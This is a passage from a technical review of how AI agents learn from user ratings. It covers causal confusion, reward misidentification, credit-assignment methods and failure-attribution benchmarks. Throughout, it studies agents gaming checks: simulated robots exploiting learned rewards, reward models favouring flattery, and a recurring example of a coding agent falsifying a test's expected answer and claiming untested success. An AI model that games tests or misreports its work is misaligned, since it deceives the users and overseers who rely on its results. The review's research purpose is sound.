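A system that can't ask the user anything can still collect many ratings and learn what the low-rated runs have in common, but that shared feature may only accompany what users disliked. Learning to rely on such a feature instead of the true cause is called causal confusion. Researchers have deliberately produced it in simulated games and robots, where they know the true cause and can check what the system learned.

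### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive by imitating recordings of an expert. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, "brake when the light is on" predicts the expert's braking very well, so the network can learn that rule and ignore pedestrians. On the road the rule is useless, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to look for pedestrians.

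De Haan and colleagues illustrated the problem with the brake light and tested it in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the previous action to some learners' input, for example as a number in the corner of the game screen. These learners needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the learner that saw the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

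De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy starts by training one network to act on many different theories of what the expert responds to. If the input has n variables, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which). They write a graph G as a list of n ones and zeros and train

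π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the input and ⊙ multiplies each variable by its one or zero, hiding the variables that G leaves out. Training uses a new random G each time, so the network learns to act under any of them.

The learner then finds the right graph through interventions, deliberately changing something and observing the result. It picks a graph, plays a whole episode using only the variables in that graph, and records the total score. It uses linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps, and tries the promising graphs more often. Alternatively, it can find the situations where different graphs lead to the most different actions and ask the expert what to do there.

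In the hill and hopping tasks, trying out graphs identified the true causes and brought performance close to that of an unconfused learner after tens of episodes. A rival method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well at hopping. In Pong and UpNDown, the learner matched one that had never seen the number. Asking the expert helped in the hill and hopping tasks but not in the Atari games. The method also needs each variable to have its own meaning. When the researchers mixed the hill task's variables together, the average reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

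The trials used only one total score per episode, so whole-run scores can be enough to separate a cause from the features that occur alongside it, if the learner chooses which runs to produce. A coding agent could hardly ask one user to tolerate tens of experimental runs, but a developer could run them with paid testers.

### Copying the last action

In a recording, a car waits at a red light for 60 frames and then accelerates for 40. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts all but one of the actions after the first, but a car that followed it would never start moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the last action from what it has recently seen.

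The experiments used six simulated robots that received their current and previous joint positions as input. In all six, the learner's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was. A two-legged walker fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some of the running robots never started moving.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the first network's internal representation, while training the first to make that prediction fail. The second network also received the correct next action, so the training did not push the first to discard information that the two actions shared. The walker's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. In the hopping task, a learner trained with a simpler version of the remedy had about ten times the ordinary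 learner's error in predicting the expert's actions, but earned more than twice the reward.

A reward model could take a similar shortcut. If users who press thumbs-down once tend to press it again in the same session, a model given the earlier ratings can predict the next one well by repeating the last, without learning anything about the agent's conduct.

### Accurate on the test set, wrong about the goal

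Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, study a case closer to a rating, because their learner is told which of two whole trajectories is better. The learner fits a reward function to these judgments with the same exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues use for comparisons, adding up the rewards of all the steps in each trajectory. A simulated robot then trains to maximize the learned reward.

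Tien and colleagues generated trajectories by having a skilled robot act at random on a share of its steps, ranging from none to all. They compared every pair of 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 judgments per task. They used a known true reward, rather than human judges, to decide each comparison.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
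|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed despite having enough training. In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour 45.0 points and the successful behaviour 3.4, so the robot had found what the learned reward favoured. Fast movement had gone with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the learned reward included a small bonus for it. The bonus made little difference on the test pairs, but a robot could collect a lot of it by spinning far faster than any arm in the data.

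In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference (say, +20 for 20 cm in front of the mouth and −20 for 20 cm behind it). While the spoon is in front, reducing the signed difference also reduces the distance. Almost all the trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons hardly distinguished the two rewards. But the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth, because the signed difference keeps falling.

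High accuracy on similar runs therefore doesn't show that a system has learned the right cause. The test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so a false rule that fitted one set also fitted the other. A developer who checks a reward model only against more ratings of the same agent has the same problem.

In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on speed, however, the two larger datasets gave a learned reward that was more or less right. A user's objections to a coding agent are unlikely to be that simple. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also points out that comparing whole trajectories makes credit assignment harder than comparing short segments, and a thumbs-down doesn't even include a second trajectory to compare.

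### Distractors, noise and missing information

Tien and colleagues then changed what the learner could see and how reliable the judgments were. In Reacher, joint angles and speeds had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features drastically improved the robot's behaviour, and the robot did worse as the researchers left more of them in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the signed difference is a relevant feature that the learner misused.

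One simulated judge answered probabilistically and got about 3% of pairs wrong. The reward learned from its judgments was at least as accurate on test pairs as one learned from a perfect judge, but it led to far worse behaviour. In one comparison, collecting more of these noisy judgments also made the behaviour worse.

Hiding a relevant feature was even worse. In one version of the feeding task, learning from preferences succeeded 97.3% of the time, but only 4.0% when the learner couldn't observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information had kept the learner from inferring the goal, not from reaching it. Similarly, if a coding agent's log leaves out whether it ran the tests, a reward model can't learn C, the objection to claiming untested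 success. It may instead penalize something visible, such as a confident final message.

In the itch-scratching task, the learner's input included all the relevant details, but it still failed. Scratching combines touching the right spot, moving between touches and not pressing too hard. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Whether an agent changed an expected answer to suit faulty code also depends on a combination of details, so a reward model given only file names and line counts may never learn it.

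### Punishing the formatter

If every run that edits a test also reformats 30 files, ratings determine only the total penalty for the two, as the theory section explained. A learning algorithm still has to divide that penalty between them, and the division can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the units used to measure each change.

Take a learner that starts every run at 10 points and sees exact scores of 10 for clean runs and −5 for runs with both faults. It counts one test edit and 30 reformatted files. If it starts with weights of zero and adjusts them gradually to reduce its squared error, it ends up with

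w_E = −15 × 1/(1² + 30²) ≈ −0.017

w_R = −15 × 30/(1² + 30²) ≈ −0.499

The reformatting takes off 14.98 points and the test edit takes off 0.02, because nearly all the blame goes to the feature with larger numbers. If the developer had recorded reformatting as yes or no, each fault would have taken off 7.5 points.

Both versions predict new runs of the same kind perfectly. But the version that uses the file count gives 9.98 to an agent that switches off the formatter and keeps falsifying tests, and −4.98 to one that repairs the parser properly and reformats 30 files. Training on this reward would discourage running the formatter but do almost nothing to discourage falsifying tests.

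The signed-distance error could also occur. If every rated run changed more files than necessary, the rule "fewer changed files is better" would fit all the ratings, and an agent that maximized a reward based on that rule would change nothing.

A system can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this happens when people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later, but the system learns as if they considered only the rewards already received. For example, a user may favour runs with plenty of testing because tests find faults. A system that learns to value testing for its own sake could keep repeating the same test even when it finds nothing new.

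Pooling ratings from different users can add another false cause. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines preference data in which the kind of request is correlated with the standard people use to judge the answer. Suppose most users who object to new packages write in Java. A reward model could learn that new packages are bad in Java projects and acceptable elsewhere, although the programming language has nothing to do with the objection.

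### Breaking the correlation

A run with only one of the two faults would help separate them, but collecting more runs from the current agent may not produce one. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from the robot's latest behaviour, obtained judgments on them, and continued training both the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the behaviour was still poor. They also tried penalizing the robot for straying from the training data, but that made things worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

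Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether choosing the comparisons carefully helps prevent this confusion. In three of their six grid tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a sign of success, so a learner can mistake still water for the aim. The agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere.

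Their method builds a ranked list of runs. It selects the run whose place in the list should reduce uncertainty the most, then collects comparisons until it finds that place. It can infer many other comparisons from the ranking, because a run that beats the fifth on the list also beats the sixth.

With the same number of questions, the ranking method failed in 2 of 25 repetitions and ordinary preference learning in 6 of 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Two established ways of choosing pairs to compare were often no better than choosing at random. Ordinary preference learning needed ten times as many comparisons to become as consistent as the ranking method. The ranking method may be sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a run relative to many others, but the experiments included little noise.

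### Asking people to mark what matters

People can also show the learner which features to use. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove a simulated car. During training, they penalized the network for responding to different parts of the image than the person had looked at. Compared with plain imitation, game scores rose by an average of 13.0%, or 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action. Driving scores rose by about 8%. In two games, the method still worked reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the demonstrations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say GABRIL isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time.

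For a coding product, the files a user opened before rating the run are roughly equivalent to gaze, although looking at a file doesn't show that the user disliked it.

If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, a robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl instead of for the cup. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets people attach markers to important objects and describe what they are doing as they demonstrate a task. The system blacks out everything in the image except the objects the person marked or named, and learns the task from what remains. It then trains another network to extract the same information from the complete image, so the robot no longer needs the markers.

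In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the robot almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while robots using other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from extra training images with known block positions, which weren't limited to the two sides.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested something closer to a rating with a comment. Their learner received comparisons between picking up a large red cube and a small blue one, each with the reason "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector ψ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method splits φ, the vector for the trajectory, into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

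φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training makes the first part explain the preference and pushes the remainder to give both trajectories equal scores.

When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, ordinary preference learning chose correctly 54.0% of the time, and the method with reasons did so 82.0% of the time. Adding the reasons only as another training target gave 62.0%. The method with reasons still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, which matters for products where few users comment.

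Part of the improvement came from more varied data, because the method also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue. Training on both tasks without reasons gave 60.0%. The reasons were artificial and always correct, whereas a user may misstate what bothered them.

### Length, style and flattery

Reward models for language show the same problem on a larger scale. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including some of the best available. It paired wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers that were either concise or wordy. One older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized wordy correct answers instead.

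Flattery also remained a problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could judge correctly, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. The models also tended to favour or penalize the writing styles of particular language models, though this effect was mostly weak.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal representations of wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from later representations. This reduced the effect of length, and similar corrections reduced the penalty for expressing doubt and the effect of an answer's position in a list. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. The method didn't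 work for flattery, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains a reward model to separate causal from non-causal features, and reports that the model's scores depend less on length and flattery. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one false cause can strengthen another: when several misleading features occur together and each carries some information about quality, correcting for length can shift training towards flattery and expressed confidence.

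*Reward Bias Substitution* also notes that human judges systematically reward flattering answers. A reward model that learns this preference has correctly identified a cause of the ratings. Better causal inference would only make the model reproduce the preference more accurately, so the developer needs evidence other than ratings to correct it.

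## Training methods that spread one reward over many steps

Even a reward model that has learned the right cause may give only one score for a whole run. A developer who trains an agent on that score, or directly on users' ratings, still has to decide how much of it to assign to each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem from January 2024 to July 2026. A coding agent's run can take 100 steps and several hundred thousand tokens. Zhang points out that the simplest methods give one wrong tool call at step 3 the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

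### The same push for every step

A common method for training agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a reward R. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, write the advantage of run i as

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token the model wrote in that run more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of A_i.

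Suppose an agent attempts the date-parsing task eight times. Seven runs repair the parser and get a reward of 1, and the 40-step run gets 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the population standard deviation is 0.33, so each good run has an advantage of +0.38 and the bad run has −2.65. All 40 steps of the bad run get −2.65, including the steps that opened the failing test and read the parsing function.

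The other seven runs can undo some of this damage. If all eight open the test the same way, seven pushes of +0.38 cancel one of −2.65, and the agent becomes no more or less likely to do so. But if only the bad run checks which date formats the documentation lists, nothing offsets the −2.65 for that sensible step.

The penalty also depends on how the other runs did. If seven of the eight had failed, each failure would get only −0.38. If all eight had failed, none would be penalized, because none did worse than average. When a user rates a single run, the group has only one member, so the reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the rating gives GRPO no training signal.

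Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) doesn't need a group. It learns from separate outputs labelled good or bad, so a developer can combine thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from different tasks and users. It works with the quantity

r = log [P(output under the model in training) / P(output under the original model)]

A thumbs-up pushes r above a reference level, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so r is a sum with one term per token. A thumbs-down pushes every term down with the same weight, so KTO, like GRPO, penalizes all 40 steps.

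Zhang groups KTO with methods that leave an implicit estimate of each token's value in the trained model, because a developer can check how much training changed each token's probability. With enough ratings, tokens that recur across bad runs should stand out, but a single thumbs-down can't show which tokens recur.

### Comparing runs that share steps

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies steps that several runs of the same task share. Two steps match if they have the same action, the same result and the same three preceding actions and observations. SALT replaces the advantages of matching steps with their average and leaves the other advantages unchanged.

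In the example, the steps that occur in all eight runs average out to zero. If the bad run and three good ones later open the same configuration file, that step gets (−2.65 + 3 × 0.38)/4 = −0.38 in each of them. The test edit at step 12 occurs only in the bad run, so it stays at −2.65.

Li and colleagues tested SALT on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things such as email, payments and shopping. GPT-4o took 18 steps to do one task, which was to like all of today's payments that involve the user's roommates. Adding SALT to GRPO raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 61.5% to 66.2%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it raised a much smaller model's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2%.

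SALT's gains depend on matching the right steps. With groups of four runs instead of eight, plain GRPO slightly outperformed SALT in ALFWorld, probably because so few runs had too little variety to compare. Defining a situation by only the last action and observation made SALT merge steps that were different, and it did worse than GRPO. With the last five, few steps matched and the advantage over GRPO mostly disappeared.

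*Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that SALT can't adjust the credit of an action that occurs only once across the runs. The paper's method can, because it estimates an action's value from the situation the action leads to. For the date-parsing run, SALT would leave the full penalty on the edited test, the new package and the reformatting if no other run included them. SALT narrows the blame to what was unusual about the bad run, which may include several things the user didn't mind.

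### Judging each action in hindsight

Another way to assign credit is to ask whether an action looks more likely once we know how the run ended. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the ratio

ρ = P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation)

*GraphHCA* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to rewrite this as the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If an agent had a 60% chance of success before a step and a 90% chance after it, ρ is 1.5. A step that cut the chance from 60% to 15% has a ρ of 0.25.

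Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, estimates ρ using the agent's own language model. It shows the model the successful outcome, measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took, and divides by the average for that run. It limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies it by the run's reward. In a successful run with a reward of 10, an action that fits the outcome well can count for 12 and a detour for 8, if we ignore a discount for distance from the end. HCAPO then combines these values with the ordinary GRPO advantage.

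With a 7-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues' method had a success rate of 91.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it had a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 66.1%, and runs took about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO figures from an earlier paper, in which another step-level method had already reached 90.8% in ALFWorld. They noticed that the model sometimes gave too little credit to preparation, such as walking to a cupboard and opening it. When they gave each step a share of the next step's credit, success in ALFWorld rose to 96.9%.

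HCAPO is much less useful for a thumbs-down. In these experiments a failed run earned 0 points, and 0 multiplied by any ratio is still 0, so the ratios can't distinguish reading the parser from falsifying the test. To find the harmful steps, a developer would have to score failure below zero and check which actions the model rates as more likely when it is told that the run failed.

### Scoring what each step changed

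Early in training, an agent may hardly ever succeed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that 96.5% of a small model's first runs failed, and that in 85.6% of the groups no run succeeded. Those groups give GRPO no training signal. But human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs still gave useful information, for example by making measurable progress.

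TRCA scores these actions against criteria that a language model writes for each type of task before training. An action earns points for revealing relevant information or completing part of the task, and loses points if the environment can't execute it. With the weights that worked best, a step earns 20% of a criterion's points whenever it meets the criterion, and the other 80% only if it is the first to do so. If a criterion is worth 0.25 points, the first step to meet it earns all 0.25, and a later step that meets it again earns 0.05. This discourages the agent from repeating itself to collect points.

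With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded in 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO in 83.3%. HCAPO reached 91.4%, but the TRCA and HCAPO papers report different results for GRPO with the same model and benchmark, so these scores don't show which of the two methods is better. Zhang declines to rank methods across papers for a similar reason.

The criteria can also reward the wrong thing. "The failing test now passes" is an obvious criterion for the date-parsing task, and step 12 meets it. Unless another criterion covers changes to expected answers, TRCA would credit the falsified test as progress. The user's thumbs-down would not change that score, because the criteria don't depend on the rating.

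### Asking a model which steps caused each failure

Gandhi and colleagues train agents without any automatic check of whether the task succeeded. Their method, DRACO, uses a language model as a judge. It proposes criteria based on the request and on each of six runs, removes duplicates, and drops any criterion that no run failed. For each run, the judge marks every remaining criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. The run's reward is

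R = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage A per run, which DRACO then divides among the steps. A step's quality q is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it. Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality of the cited ones. In a run with a negative advantage, each step has a weight of 1 − q, so the worst steps count the most. If all steps are equally long,

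step advantage = A × (the step's weight) / (the average weight)

Suppose the date-parsing run again has an advantage of −2.65. The judge cites steps 12, 19, 27 and 40 for failures and steps 1 and 2 for passes.

| Steps | Quality | Weight | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 19, 27 and 40 | 0 | 1 | −3.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The other 34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −2.65 |

The 34 uncited steps keep the penalty they had under GRPO. DRACO protects a good step only if the judge cites it for passing something. If the judge had cited only the four failures, every step would have a weight of 1, and the whole run would get −2.65 again.

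DRACO raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on AppWorld from 69.4% to 85.3%. Training the same model with GRPO on the true outcomes reached 80.0%. Assigning credit to steps accounted for only 3.2 points of DRACO's 15.9-point gain, since the version without it reached 82.1%. Even random rewards brought the model to 74.0%. When the judge used one fixed list of criteria for all tasks, step credit added only 0.8 points, presumably because general criteria rarely point to particular steps. Gandhi and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much results vary by chance, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

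They also acknowledge that better results on tasks don't prove that the credit reached the right steps, since an agent can improve even when the method credits the wrong ones. The choice of judge matters too. When the agent's own model was the judge, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that the stronger judge had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that the stronger judge had passed. A judge this lenient could easily overlook the fault that annoyed the user.

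### Correcting only a few steps

All the methods so far make actions more or less likely, but a penalty for editing the test doesn't specify that the agent should repair the parser instead. In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's model supplies that information. After a failed run, it rereads the complete trajectory, picks at most three steps that contributed to the failure, and writes a correction for each. For step 12, the correction might be "The expected answer was right; repair the parsing function instead."

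The model then acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's input is the history up to the chosen step plus the correction, and the student's input is the same history without it. Training brings the student's probabilities for the tokens of that step closer to the teacher's. The other steps don't contribute to this training, so the model isn't penalized for opening the test or reading the parser.

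Yeo and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a benchmark where agents must call functions correctly over several turns. The model averaged 25.94% before training, 31.56% after GRPO and 41.88% after HINT-SD. Applying corrections to the whole failed run gave 30.78%. Judging every step by what happened immediately afterwards gave 28.28%, which fits the researchers' argument that a mistake may only become visible several steps later.

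Yeo and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the agent receives a correction. Giving it at the start of a new attempt raised the success rate by 2.68 points over an attempt without it. Replaying the failed run up to the chosen step and giving the same correction there raised the rate by 8.67 points. This is fairly direct evidence that the chosen steps were good places to intervene. However, they checked the choice of steps against another language model's labels, not human ones.

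### What works with one user's rating

Most of these methods need several runs of the same task, a reliable score for each run, or both, but a displeased user provides only one run and one negative rating.

| Method | How it chooses the steps | What it needs | With a single thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | It treats all steps alike | Several scored runs of one task | Learns nothing |
| KTO | It treats all steps alike | Labelled outputs, which can come from different tasks | Penalizes the whole run |
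| SALT | It averages over steps that runs share | Several scored runs of one task | Has no other runs to compare |
| HCAPO | It asks which actions fit a successful outcome | Several scored runs, some of them successful | Can't separate the steps of a failed run |
| TRCA | It checks each step against prepared criteria | Criteria for the type of task; training compares steps across eight runs | Can score the steps, but ignores the user's objection |
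| DRACO | A judge cites steps for each criterion | A judge; training compares six runs | Can cite steps from one run |
| HINT-SD | The model rereads the run and picks steps | A run known to have failed | Can pick and correct steps from one run |

Only DRACO and HINT-SD can analyze a single disliked run after the fact and identify the steps at fault. A developer could take the thumbs-down as a sign that something went wrong and use a model to find the step. But the choice of step would then depend on the model's assessment of the run, which may differ from the user's. Separately, models may pick the wrong step even when there is a correct answer.

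A judge would probably notice the falsified test, since most programmers would call that a serious fault. But under the invented posterior from the theory section, a judge that always names the test edit has only a 36% chance of being right about this user, however good its reasons. If the user actually disliked the 30 reformatted files, the agent would learn to leave expected answers alone and might reformat the files again. That is still an improvement, because few users want falsified tests, but the agent would have learned it from the judge rather than from the user.

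If the user objected to how slow the whole run was, HINT-SD would still select particular steps as faulty and might wrongly correct three good ones.

The developer could give the judge more information about the user, such as earlier complaints or the files they opened before giving the rating, which would bring the judge's choice closer to an inference about this person. But Zhang describes credit assignment as "largely unsolved" when the reward is uncertain or subjective, and gives a user's satisfaction with a personal assistant as an example.

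### Replaying the run for a simulated user

A system with only one run can generate more runs by changing a step and letting the agent continue from there. Zhang defines a step's credit as the average difference in reward between taking that step and taking a specified alternative from the same restored situation. For the date-parsing task, the system would restore the project as it was before step 12, have the agent repair the parser instead, and let it finish.

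The user won't rate dozens of such variants, but a learned model of the user could predict the ratings. A developer might train one on records of real coding sessions, as Wang and colleagues did with their critic. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of a thumbs-down for the actual run, 70% for a variant without the reformatting, and 30% for a variant with a proper repair instead of the test edit. The reformatting then accounts for 10 percentage points and the test edit for 50.

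These figures are meaningful only if the restored situation matches the original. A system can copy a project's files, but it can't always reset an outside service, and feeding the old conversation back to the agent restores neither the files nor the service. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical replays to measure how much they differ by chance. If the predicted probability of a thumbs-down varies between 70% and 90% when nothing has changed, a difference of 10 points means little.

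If either the edited test or the reformatting is enough for a thumbs-down, removing one fault at a time can also make both look harmless. Some methods in Zhang's survey instead use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding a fault over every possible order of adding them, and here gives each fault half the blame. Calculating it exactly requires testing every combination of faults, which means 32 variants for five faults and over a trillion for 40 separate steps, so in practice these methods use a sample.

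The simulated user's mistakes are harder to fix. Suppose it attributes the low rating almost entirely to the reformatted files, as in the earlier formatter example. It would predict a much better rating if the agent had left the files alone, but almost no improvement if the agent had repaired the parser. More replays would average out the agent's random behaviour, but each one would repeat this error.

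Trying many variants can also lead the system to blame a step that didn't matter. Suppose changing any single step would make no difference to the real user, and the model's predictions for 40 variants have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The best-looking variant would still appear to lower the chance of a thumbs-down by about 32 points on average.

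The simulated user's input must also match what the real user saw. If the input includes the whole trajectory, the model will predict an objection to the untested claim at step 40, which the real user may have missed. If its training data came mostly from other people, it will predict their objections rather than the real user's.

Because of these errors, using the simulated user's predictions to choose a question is safer than training the agent on them directly. The system could ask the user one of the counterfactual questions described earlier and show them the replayed run. A truthful answer would also test the simulated user. If the answer differed from the prediction, that would be a reason to distrust the other predictions about this person.

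## Tests of finding the decisive step in a finished run

Methods such as DRACO and HINT-SD depend on a language model to pick out the steps that spoiled a run. Researchers have also tested this skill separately, using failed runs in which people had marked the faulty step. In this task, called failure attribution, a model is given the record of a run and must name the earliest step whose error caused the failure.

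### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task along with a benchmark, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer real-world questions. In a team, one agent might browse the web while another writes code. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, none of which has more than 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

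Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds, the mistake at step t was decisive. The benchmark's answer is the earliest such step:

t\* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

If failure in the date-parsing run means that the parser is still broken, the decisive step t\* is step 12, where the agent changed the test instead of the code.

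Three experts chose the decisive steps by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in all. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues had language models read the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model gets the whole log and names the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In the binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it didn't have the correct answer to the question the agents were working on.

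| Way of reading | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. Reading step by step was better for naming the exact step in the long logs, but every method did worse than guessing at this on the short ones. Reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the right one in 43.1% of the long logs, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

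### Newer models and their internal activations

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several models directly for the failing step. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short logs, which averaged about 9 steps, at 52.4%. Opus 4.8 had the best on the long logs, which averaged about 29 steps, at 39.3%.

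These percentages correspond to 33 of 63 short logs and 11 of 28 long ones, so the test set seems to be about half the benchmark. With 28 logs, a score of 39.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 58%. The 3.6-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the long logs comes from a single log. The results show real progress since GPT-4o but are weak evidence for ranking the current models.

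Zheng and colleagues also examined seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to see whether their internal activations contained more information than their answers. They recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

s(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the rescaled list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned from logs with known failing steps. The probe selects the step with the highest score.

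| Method, across the seven small models | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of prompting | 11% to 24% | 4% to 18% |
| Probe | 37% to 48% | 18% to 29% |
| Grafting | 22% to 38% | 11% to 29% |

Grafting is a way to improve the model's own answer. It finds the attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier text to use) that focus on the failing step, then strengthens the signal for that step in the heads that most affect the answer.

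Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probes and answers a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled logs. A probe could gain accuracy just by learning which agents usually make the mistakes, or where in a log the experts tended to place them. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that activations only partly separated root-cause steps from other steps, and they trained a further network to make the difference clearer. Even the best probe scored below the best large models' ordinary answers.

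Probes also need many labelled runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are expensive and often ambiguous. One user's thumbs-down does not provide any of these labels.

### Telling harmful mistakes from harmless ones

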